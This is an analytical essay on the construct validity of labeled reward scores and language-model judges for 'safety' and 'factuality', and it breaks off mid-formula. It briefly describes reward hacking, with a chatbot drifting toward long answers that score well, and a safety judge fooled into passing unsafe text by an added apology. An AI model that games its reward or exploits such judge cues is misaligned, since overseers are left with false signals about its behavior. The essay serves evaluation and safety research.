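# Do reward scores labeled "safety" and "factuality" measure what they name?

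## What a labeled reward score is, and what it means for the label to be true

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to express how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Some reward models return several numbers, each labeled with a property such as "safety" or "factuality". Developers also get such numbers by asking a language model, called a judge, to grade responses. A labeled score is a number with a property's name attached, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge.

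Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot says the combination raises the risk of bleeding and recommends calling the pharmacist. It then adds, falsely, that ibuprofen leaves the body within an hour anyway. A reward model scores the answer 0.9 for "safety" and 0.5 for "factuality".

Both scores look reasonable, but nobody can tell from one response whether their labels are true. Roughly, a label is true if the property it names is what raises or lowers the score. The safety score could be high because the answer warns about bleeding, or just because it mentions a pharmacist, as cautious answers tend to. The factuality score could be middling because of the false statement, or because the answer is short and cites nothing. The false statement might also be a safety problem if it encourages someone to take the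 pill.

### How developers train and use reward models

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another model, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, take as their starting point. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

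P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score from this kind of model therefore has no absolute meaning unless the developer ties the scale to something else, and a 0.9 for "safety" doesn't necessarily mean "90% safe".

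The developer then uses the scores in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This can amplify any flaw in the score. If long answers happen to score well, the chatbot drifts toward long answers, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models do much the same job as the automatic metrics researchers have long used to evaluate generated text, and have many of the same problems. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations Gehrmann counted crossed between the two research fields.

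### Four ways to make a labeled score

A developer can get several scores out of one model by adding heads. A language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a head is a small output layer that converts this list into a single score, often by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Fang and colleagues put two heads on one shared network to return a mean and a variance (roughly, how good the response is and how much people would disagree about it). The same construction works for named properties if the developer fits one set of weights to ratings of safety and another to ratings of factuality. ArmoRM, which *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) still counted among four leading reward models, works this way, and HelpSteer2 is a well-known collection of ratings of named properties. Only the ratings can tie the "safety" weights to safety,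 because the arithmetic is the same whatever the score is called.

A developer can instead train a separate model for each property. Llama Guard, for example, classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe according to a written list of hazards such as violence and weapons. For factuality, researchers have trained models on human judgments of whether a source article supports a summary. Separate models don't share a representation, which removes one way the scores could contaminate each other, but whether each label is true still depends on the model's training data.

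To use a judge, the developer writes grading instructions, called a rubric, in which each item is a criterion. The training method in *SAVeR²* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade responses on dimensions named Think, Answer, Consistent and Helpful. A judge is quick to set up because adding a labeled score takes only a new sentence in the rubric. However, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that language models often interpret a criterion differently from how the prompt defines it.

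Finally, a program can compute the score. For factuality, it might split a response into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and report the share that the search confirms. The warfarin answer makes two checkable claims, and a search should confirm one, which gives a score of 0.5. This is the most transparent of the four methods, but it often still relies on a judge model, because a language model usually splits and checks the claims.

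### Why developers want them

A single overall score can show a developer that a response did badly, but not why. With separate scores, the developer can see that the warfarin answer needs to be more accurate rather than more cautious.

They also let the developer adjust how much each quality counts. A composite score combines several labeled scores into one number, usually as a weighted sum. For example, a second answer to the warfarin question might be more accurate but blunter, scoring 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for factuality. With equal weights, the original answer gets 0.70 and the blunter one 0.75, so training favors the blunter one. If the developer raises the safety weight to 0.8 and lowers the factuality weight to 0.2, the original gets 0.82 and the blunter one 0.66, so training favors the original.

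The third attraction of labeled scores is that they help with auditing. An outside reviewer can look at a record of safety scores and weights and form a view of what the company was training for, which an unnamed reward would not allow.

All of this depends on the names being accurate. If the "safety" score mostly responds to apologetic wording, then raising its weight makes the chatbot more apologetic, and the reviewer sees the "safety" score rise.

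### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests named for attributes like "anxiety" and "intelligence". Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and its work produced the term "construct validity". *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. It defines a construct as an attribute that investigators assume people have and test performance reflects. A reward score describes a response rather than a person, but *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) explicitly extends the principles to scores for objects and institutions.

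Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That figure, with a description of the sample and conditions, is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if the investigator claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, he needs further evidence to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. He could check, for example, whether the test also predicts sweating under a threat unrelated to school. Similarly, a reward score might predict quite well which responses a company's reviewers will flag, but labeling it "safety" makes a further claim that needs its own evidence.

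Cronbach and Meehl thought construct validation necessary whenever no outside standard is fully adequate, which is usually the case for safety and often for factuality. Human verdicts are the obvious standard, but they are measurements too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rated a patient as "rigid" because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating is not clearly a better measure of rigidity than the test it was supposed to check.

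They also treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to estimate it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the investigator has defined creativity as independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity, though this lower bound is tentative because the test and the problem might share some irrelevant influence. The true figure would lie between 36% and 84%. An auditor could make the same calculation for a "factuality" score by correlating it with response length and with an expert's fact-check, and would probably get a similarly wide range.

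Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this definition to HarmBench, a set of requests designed to elicit harmful behavior. They asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 language models passed which items. If so, a statistical model with one underlying dimension should predict held-out results about as well as one with several. But the best one-dimensional model had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model that separated direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. This is evidence against treating the average HarmBench score as a measure of a single tendency to refuse, though it doesn't prove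 that three distinct tendencies exist, and it covers only this pool of models.

One definition treats validity as a degree of support, and the other treats it as a fact about causes. I doubt the difference matters much to an auditor, because evidence about what makes a score change is relevant to both.

Messick's emphasis, that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, is more useful in practice. A score that rises whenever a response declines a request may measure refusal well but safety poorly, and changing its name from "safety" to "refusal" can be enough to make the label true.

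This vocabulary reached machine learning late. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019, published in conference proceedings in 2021), Jacobs and Wallach argued that computer scientists tended to confuse constructs with their operationalizations, the procedures that turn a construct into a number. One of their cases is a model that American health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The model operationalized need for care as cost of care, and it may have predicted cost perfectly well. But Black patients had incurred lower costs than other patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Chehbouni and colleagues later applied Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language-model judges.

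### Reliability is not validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score across raters, repetitions or wordings. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a school evaluation model. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so something was wrong with the score. But a consistent score can also be wrong, as an invented example shows. Two judges each grade three responses for "factuality" three times on a ten-point scale. Each response makes ten claims, and someone has checked by hand how many are correct.

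| Response | Correct claims, out of 10 | Judge P | Judge Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 8, 9 |
| B | 6 | 7, 7, 7 | 4, 7, 7 |
| C | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 2, 5, 2 |

Judge P is perfectly reliable but ranks the responses backwards, perhaps because the worst one sounds the most confident. Judge Q's scores vary from reading to reading, but their averages are 9, 6 and 3, which is exactly right. Averaging repeated readings corrects Q's kind of error but not P's. Anyone who took only one reading of each response from Q might still get a 4 for B and a 5 for C, and rank them the wrong way round.

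Chehbouni and colleagues found that research on judges had concentrated on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored. In an experiment by Gehrmann, several language models judged whether news articles supported their summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the judges matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Part of that gap must come from the labels, because human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. But a dedicated model correlated 0.59 with the same labels, against 0.42 to 0.50 for the judges, so the labels contained some information that the judges did not use. The dedicated model had trained on data from the same source, and may have learned the annotators' habits along with their good judgment. In either case, the two judges' 89% agreement is not evidence that they were right.

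### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick identified two main threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every assessment. A score can leave out part of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or vary with things outside it, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

Safety scores often miss what happens over a long conversation. A user can split a dangerous request into a series of innocent-looking questions, and a scorer that evaluates one exchange at a time may pass every answer. Many safety benchmarks have the same limitation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed rely on single-turn interactions. Factuality scores based on the share of confirmed claims don't account for omissions. A response with two claims, both confirmed, scores 1.0, while a response with eighteen of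 its twenty claims confirmed scores 0.9, even though most readers would learn far more from the second. This is a defect if "factuality" was supposed to include completeness.

Safety scores can respond to things other than safety. In the clearest case, Chehbouni and colleagues describe experiments in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless, even though the text was just as dangerous. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant easiness, where an extraneous cue makes a score too high. A scoring rule can also inflate scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a benchmark on which models label records of AI agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, and found that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five real models.

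The usual concern about factuality scores is that they measure how well a response is written instead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested the reward model released with Tulu 3, an open language model, on pairs of responses in which one stuck to a supplied text and the other departed from it. Pairs built from fixed templates and pairs of real outputs gave conflicting results. The paper attributes this to the real departures being fluent, well-structured corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality. That reward model gives one overall score, so no label was false in this case, but a score labeled "faithfulness" that behaved the same way would be mislabeled.

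Whether something is irrelevant to a score depends on how the quality being measured is defined. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of a broader construct that some educators call mathematical power. Similarly, a considerate tone might be noise in a score for "physical safety" but part of what a score for "safe handling of a distressed user" is meant to measure.

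### One name for different things, different names for one thing

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they capture different things because their names differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first term to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives more recent examples. Questionnaires for "orderliness" include both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which seem to be about different traits, while "I finish whatever I begin" could serve equally well for "grit" or "conscientiousness".

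Jingle can easily arise among safety scores. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared methods for making chatbots safer, using five judges that each returned a safety score. One competing method, MUSE-D, beat another, MTSA, under three of the judges and lost to it under the other two. Close scores can swap places by chance, and the judges had something in common, since they all ranked one version of the paper's own method first or second on every benchmark. But a developer choosing between MUSE-D and MTSA on "safety" would have chosen differently depending on the judge.

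When one judge returns many scores, the risk is jangle, which means assuming that two scores measure different things because they have different names. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A developer who sees high scores on both may therefore count one favorable result as two.

Of the two, jingle seems to get less attention. *Beyond redundancy* attributes this to the tools: standard statistical methods pick up redundant measures fairly easily. Catching a jingle takes a comparison with an independent measure of the same construct, and researchers rarely make a thorough one. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviewed 17 influential language-processing papers that proposed measures of social constructs, and found one that fully did so, twelve that partly did and four that did not. (It calls the resulting confusion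 a jangle fallacy, but two measures of "bias" that track different things are a jingle by the original definition.)

Statistics cannot settle every case, because people can disagree about what the label means. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Given the same evidence, the second could conclude that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. The meaning of "safety" varies at least as much. To one developer it means refusing dangerous requests, and to another it also means answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The second developer would have good reason to reject a score that rises with every refusal, even though it might satisfy the first.

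## Define the property and the intended use

An audit starts with a written definition of the property and a statement of what the score is for. Without them, a developer can explain away almost any result. Suppose a developer defines its "safety" score as "how safe, responsible and appropriate the response is". If an auditor shows that adding an apology changes the score, the developer can defend an increase by saying that apologizing is responsible, or a decrease by saying that needless apologies are inappropriate.

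A useful definition rules out some results. For example, a "safety" score could be defined as one that falls as a response gives more practical help toward injuring someone, regardless of tone or length. Under this definition, removing the quantities from bomb-making instructions should raise the score. Adding an apology to the instructions, or rewriting a polite refusal as a rude one, should not change the score. If any of these predictions fails by more than the score's ordinary variation, the company has to change either the label or the scorer.

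The definition also has to specify whether the score applies to the response alone, the response together with the prompt, or the whole conversation. The same information about the maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to someone with a toothache but dangerous to someone who has just mentioned suicide. It helps to include a few borderline cases with their correct verdicts, written before anyone looks at the scores.

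### Four meanings of "safety"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how thieves steal modern cars, and it answers, "Mostly they relay the signal from the key fob by your front door, or they wait for someone dumb enough to leave the engine running. Keep the fob in a metal tin." The answer doesn't name any equipment or give any steps.

| What "safety" means | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing risky requests | 0 | It answered a question about a crime |
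| Not giving usable harmful help | 1 | A thief would learn almost nothing from it |
| Following the developer's policy | 0 or 1 | Policies differ on general information about crime |
| Inoffensive tone | 0 | It calls some victims dumb |

A scorer that accurately measures any one of these properties could seem inaccurate to someone who had another in mind. "Safety" has traditionally meant refusal, and refusal benchmarks still use that meaning. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes recent research as shifting toward judging the content of the response instead.

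### How OpenAI changed its definition

OpenAI made this shift in August 2025. It had trained its earlier model o3 to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Both asked for the same details of the battery, wiring and circuit. One was worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. A scorer that only checked whether the model refused openly malicious prompts might have passed both responses, even though the first gave the details that the second withheld.

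The new policy on illicit behavior judges a response by whether it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, so the answer about key fobs would probably pass. The older policy called for refusing anything too close to advice on wrongdoing, so the same answer might well have failed under it.

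OpenAI built the new definition into the reward for GPT-5. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the policy and another for how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 1 therefore gets a reward of 0, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.5. A bare refusal also gets a low reward because it isn't very helpful, but a refusal that explains itself and offers a real alternative can get a high one.

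The prompt still matters under the new policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to someone else. The same response can therefore be safe after one prompt and unsafe after another, so a scorer that reads only the response cannot measure this property.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated safety in three ways, and their results give some idea of how much the definitions differ. One model graded responses against the policy. Another, which did not see the policy, rated how much harm the responses could do. Human reviewers, who did not see it either, rated the risk that each response would enable harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the harm grader rated 42.7% of o3's policy violations as moderate or high in harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Most violations by either model were therefore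 rated low or negligible, which shows that breaking the policy is different from doing harm, even at the company that wrote the policy.

The definition of safety can change which model counts as safer. Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with the new method. On malicious requests about illicit behavior, the model with the new training broke the policy slightly more often, but they argue that these extra failures were probably less harmful. On those requests, the model was less safe if safety means following the policy, but perhaps safer if it means avoiding harm. Overall, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse.

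Other developers may not use OpenAI's definition of safety. A year later, *ALTSTEER* still separated requests to answer from requests to refuse, and worked on what the model writes after refusing. An auditor who compares "safety" scores from different developers or years needs to know which definition each score is based on.

### Five meanings of "factuality"

Suppose a student pastes in a 1995 encyclopedia article and asks the chatbot to use it to answer two homework questions: how many planets are there, and which is the smallest? The chatbot replies, "There are definitely eight planets, and Mercury is the smallest."

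The reply scores 1.0 if factuality means the share of claims that are true, as it does in most claim-checking measures. It scores 0 if factuality means support by the given source, because the article lists nine planets and calls Pluto the smallest. A reply that repeated the article would get the opposite scores. If factuality includes coverage of what matters, the chatbot's reply scores poorly because it doesn't mention that astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, which the student needs to know to make sense of the article.

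"Factuality" can also mean that a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. The word "definitely" seems fine for a settled matter like this one, but a proper test requires many replies, to check whether about 90% of the claims the chatbot presents as 90% certain are true.

Finally, some people use "factuality" to mean honesty, which requires that the chatbot's statements match what the underlying model represents as true. Two models could produce the same sentence about Mercury, one honestly and the other not. A scorer that reads only the text could not distinguish the two cases, so an "honesty" score from an ordinary reward model needs evidence from outside the response.

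The right definition depends on the intended use. A tool that summarizes medical records should stick to the records, while a tool that answers health questions should correct an outdated leaflet. The Tulu 3 reward model tends to give fluent corrections higher scores, which would be a fault in a scorer for the first tool but could be a merit for the second.

### Does the property have to exist?

Validity theorists disagree about how much a definition of validity has to claim. Messick treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation and counts the consequences of using the score as part of the evidence. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed the stricter definition that Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench, in which the attribute must exist and cause the differences in scores. Validity is then a property of the test, which could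 be valid even if nobody had evidence that it was. This definition also excludes consequences, so a safety score could be valid even if using it ruined a product.

An auditor who follows Messick first identifies what people will conclude from the score and how they will act on it, then looks for evidence on both, including side effects. Messick separated harm caused by bad measurement from harm caused by accurate measurement. Suppose training a chatbot on a "safety" score makes it stop telling patients the correct dose of their medicine. The harm comes from bad measurement if the score drops whenever a drug's name appears. But if the score correctly detects doses that the developer chose to withhold, the harm comes from the developer's policy, and a better scorer won't prevent it.

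An auditor who follows Borsboom and colleagues must identify something in the response that could produce the score, then study how it does so. They want validation research to focus on this process rather than on how the attribute relates to other attributes. "Contains working instructions for making a weapon" describes a property that a response either has or lacks. "Appropriateness" is more doubtful because it may refer only to raters' differing reactions. If so, no scorer can measure it, and the developer should choose a narrower label.

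A definition can satisfy both approaches in just two sentences, one on how people should read and use the score and one on which feature of the response should change it.

### Properties that cause their signs, and properties made of parts

The causal condition suits some constructs better than others. Anxiety, if it is a real attribute, makes people sweat and sleep badly. Because these symptoms share a cause, they should tend to occur together, and a questionnaire with many such items loses little if it drops one. Psychometricians call this a reflective measure. They call a measure of socioeconomic status formative, because socioeconomic status consists of income and education rather than causing them. Income and education need not correlate, and dropping income changes what the measure means.

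*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom et al., 2003) argues that the usual statistical models of reflective measures make sense only if the underlying attribute is real. It also warns that a model of differences between people does not show what happens within any one person. Similarly, a safety score might separate safe responses from unsafe ones across a large data set but not change when someone edits a single response to make it safer.

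"Safety" is often formative. A developer might use it to mean no help with weapons, no private addresses and no slurs. A response that reveals an address has no particular reason to contain a slur, so weak correlations between the parts are not evidence against the total. Stewart and colleagues found that a single dimension fits HarmBench poorly, which is a problem for reading its average as one tendency to refuse, but not for reading it as a tally of separate hazards. Anyone who reads it as a tally has to justify the choice of parts and the way they are combined. The causal condition still applies to each part, so a score for "no private addresses" should respond to private addresses.

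A scheme for reviewing AI tutors shows how both a score's parts and its name can mislead. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the feedback that other models wrote on computer science assignments. For one of its scores, "Safety/Factuality", the reviewing model checks whether the feedback contradicts the student's work or the assignment, contradicts itself, or contradicts known facts. Feedback scores 100 if it has none of these errors and 0 if it has any. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 80.5, so 39 of its 200 pieces of feedback had at least one error. If the score had been an average of the three checks, the same feedback would have scored 89.2.

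Self-contradiction was rare and correlated only 0.22 with the total, while the other two errors each correlated above 0.83. Qian and colleagues kept it because even a rare error can mislead a student, which is sound reasoning for a formative score. But in their score for educational effectiveness, they treat a correlation of 0.03 as statistical support for giving personal praise no weight. If a weak correlation is no reason to drop self-contradiction, it isn't much of a reason to drop praise either. Educational theory about what helps students offers a better argument in both cases.

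The word "safety" in the name is a bigger problem, because none of the three checks tests for harmful content. Feedback that humiliated a student without misstating anything would score 100, although a separate tone rating, which counts toward "content quality", should catch it. A school would be mistaken to rely on the "safety" label to protect students from abusive feedback. "Factuality" is a fair label if it covers both truth and support by a source.

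### Each use needs its own argument

Even a score with an accurate label may be unfit for a particular decision. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has led people to confuse whether evidence supports the meaning of a score with whether it supports a given use. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats both questions as part of validation but requires an argument for each. The auditor writes out every claim that leads from the score to the decision, then evaluates each one. More ambitious uses involve more claims, so they need more support.

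In Kane's scheme, the chain usually runs from scoring a performance, to generalizing beyond the particular sample, to extrapolating to the real setting, to making a decision. Qian and colleagues propose using their scores to hold back bad feedback before students see it. The chain for that use looks like this:

- **Scoring.** The reviewing model has to flag the right feedback. Its agreement with human labels on the three errors was 0.362, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human coders averaged 0.704 when they checked their own consistency.
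- **Generalization.** The results have to hold for other assignments. All the coursework came from computer science courses at one university or imitated work from them.
- **Extrapolation.** The flagged errors have to be ones that would mislead students in practice. No student received any of the feedback.
- **Decision.** Holding feedback back has to do more good than harm, even though each false alarm delays or removes something useful. Nobody has tested this.

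The scoring step alone makes it risky to rely on the score for individual students. The score might still be good enough to compare tutor models, because some of its mistakes would average out over hundreds of pieces of feedback. But that comparison is only fair if the mistakes don't favor one model's style over another's.

The requirements for a "safety" score depend on how it is used. To choose the safer of two answers to the same prompt, developers only need a score that ranks them correctly. To block every answer that scores below 0.3, they need a given score to mean the same thing for a question about cooking as for one about chemistry. Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt does not guarantee this, because the Bradley–Terry formula would fit just as well if every answer about chemistry scored a point higher. To train a chatbot, they also need the score to stay accurate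 on the kinds of answer that the chatbot learns to write because they score well. A company that announces "our model is now safer" needs a score that meets all these requirements and a set of prompts that resembles what its users ask.

### Checking a rubric against the definition

If the score comes from a judge, experts can compare the rubric with the definition before anyone runs the judge. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a panel lists the objectives the rubric should serve and weights each one. The panel then rates every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. Combining these ratings with the points for each criterion shows how much of the score goes to each objective.

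In this invented rubric for "safety" in answers to the warfarin question, the panel considers warning about dangers and explaining when to get urgent help equally important.

| Criterion | Share of points | Rating for "warns about dangers" | Rating for "explains when to get urgent help" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Advises against taking ibuprofen without asking first | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
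| Mentions a doctor or pharmacist | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each rating by 3 and multiplying by the share of points gives 0.80 for warnings and 0.07 for urgent help. Warnings therefore get 92% of the coverage and urgent help gets 8%, although the panel wanted an even split. Messick would call this "construct underrepresentation."

Aich and colleagues summarize the match in one number, representativeness, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two distributions). This rubric scores 0.83, but a rubric that ignored urgent help completely would still score 0.69. The separate percentages are more informative, so an auditor should look at those first.

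Asking experts whether each criterion belongs is not enough, because it only covers criteria already in the rubric. The traditional statistic for that question is the content validity ratio, (n − N/2) / (N/2), where n of the N experts call the criterion essential. With five experts, four votes give 0.6 and two give −0.2. When Aich and colleagues deleted about half the criteria from rubrics written by human experts, the average ratio did not fall much. Merging several criteria into one even raised the rubrics' average relevance, because a merged criterion touches on more objectives, although it is harder to grade.

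The points assigned to each criterion also need checking. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, criteria worth more points tended to be those the panel considered less essential. In the worst case for each rubric, a response could fail one essential criterion and still keep 95% of the score, averaged across all 60 rubrics. That may be tolerable for an essay, but in a safety rubric the failed criterion could be the one about giving someone a lethal dose. This is a reason to let failure on some criteria override the whole score, as OpenAI's product and the tutoring scheme both do.

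However, the panel in these experiments consisted of five expert personas that GPT-5.5 wrote for each task, while the rubrics came from human experts. The ten "backwards" rubrics are therefore cases where GPT-5.5's judgment differed from the human experts', and either could be wrong. The deletion and merging results are more reliable because the experimenters knew what damage they had done, but GPT-5.5 did the scoring there as well. An auditor should recruit people who know the field and ask them to list the objectives before they see the rubric, because seeing it first may lead them to overlook the same things its author did.

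## Trace the label back to the data behind it

A trained score reflects the ratings collected under its name. If the crowdworkers who rated "safety" mostly gave low ratings to rude responses, the score measures rudeness, and writing a careful definition of safety later won't change that. After defining the property, the auditor should therefore find the ratings and ask four questions about them.

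- Who gave the ratings? Crowdworkers, pharmacists and GPT-4 overlook different things.
- What instructions did they have? Raters without a definition make up their own.
- Which prompts and responses did they see? Nothing supports the score on kinds of conversation that nobody rated.
- What else varied with the ratings? If the safe responses were also the short ones, a model could learn either.

A judge often hasn't been trained on ratings for the specific label. Developers tend to trust it because it agrees with some set of human labels, so the same questions apply to that set.

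### How ArmoRM got its 19 objectives

ArmoRM is a useful case because its developers listed the source of every label. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They merged eight datasets containing 19 kinds of rating, called objectives, and gave each objective its own head. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses in HelpSteer for five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback for another five, including truthfulness and honesty. Most of the other objectives concern code or overall quality. Only one is about safety, and it comes from true-or-false labels in the BeaverTails dataset.

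Under the heads is Llama-3 8B, a language model that most of the same researchers had already trained, in an earlier project, to predict which responses people prefer. Wang and colleagues froze it, so that only the heads could change, and chose the heads' weights w to minimize the average of

‖wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

Here f(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network produces for prompt x and response y, wᵀf(x, y) is the list of predicted ratings, and r is the list of actual ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For BeaverTails, safe is 1 and unsafe is 0. The formula adds up squared errors, so a prediction of 0.7 for a safe answer contributes 0.09.

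No response has all 19 ratings. One from HelpSteer, for example, has five, none of them for safety. Because training ignores the missing ratings and the network is frozen, the heads can't influence one another. The safety weights depend only on the 30,000 labels from BeaverTails, so an auditor has only one dataset to read. However, the heads share the network's representation. If learning to predict preferences made the network drop a distinction, such as the one between a confident answer and a correct one, no head can recover it.

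### What "safe" meant in BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from 7,774 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, answered each prompt several times. A crowdworker checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including terrorism, animal abuse and controversial political topics. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, and 43% of the answers met this standard.

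The crowdworkers judged the question and answer together, so a good answer to a nasty question could count as safe, which makes the label closer to "not giving harmful help" than to "refusing". The label covers more than physical injury, because a partisan answer about an election might count as unsafe. But it may be too narrow for some uses, since no category is devoted to bad medical advice, and the closest is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. It's hard to say how a crowdworker would have classified the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, let alone how a head trained on these labels would score it.

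The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. The training data contained very few ordinary questions, so when the safety head scores a recipe or tax advice, it extrapolates from answers to questions about crime and drugs.

Because only one crowdworker labeled each answer, we can't calculate how often crowdworkers would have agreed. A later version of the dataset has an average of 3.3 labels per answer. Its crowdworkers agreed about safety 82% of the time, compared with about 51% if they had assigned the same proportions of labels at random. Ji and colleagues warn that their crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, so some of that agreement could reflect shared assumptions.

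### What "truthfulness" and "honesty" meant in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 64,000 instructions and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. The researchers gave GPT-4 the four responses together, with a written description of every score, and had it score each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. GPT-4 also had to give reasons for its scores.

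A truthful response was supposed to be consistent with the instructions, with real-world knowledge and with itself. The rating therefore combines truth with support by a source. A response can have one without the other, as in the example of the outdated encyclopedia, so a low rating doesn't show which is missing. Some of the instructions came from datasets with reference answers, but for many others the 2023 version of GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. A response that repeated a mistake GPT-4 would have made itself could easily have received a high rating.

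An honest response was supposed to show the limits of the model's knowledge. GPT-4 scored each response from its text alone, so the score could measure only whether the response sounded suitably unsure. "Expressed uncertainty" would be a safer name for the score.

If the best models had a recognizable style, a reward model could learn the style instead of the quality. To reduce this risk, Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same family, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad responses. This should help, although larger models may still write more fluently as well as more accurately.

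The main evidence offered for the ratings is that a reward model trained on the average of the four scores predicted human preferences better than earlier open models, with 66.8% accuracy across four test sets. This supports the average as a measure of what people prefer. But the accuracy could have been just as high if GPT-4 had given each response nearly the same score on all four aspects, so it isn't evidence that each score measures the aspect it is named for.

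### The gate and the verbosity penalty

To rank responses, ArmoRM has to turn its 19 scores into one. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights too rigid, because safety matters more for a dangerous prompt than for a math problem. They trained a small network, called a gate, to set the weights according to the prompt:

R = g₁(x)r′₁ + g₂(x)r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

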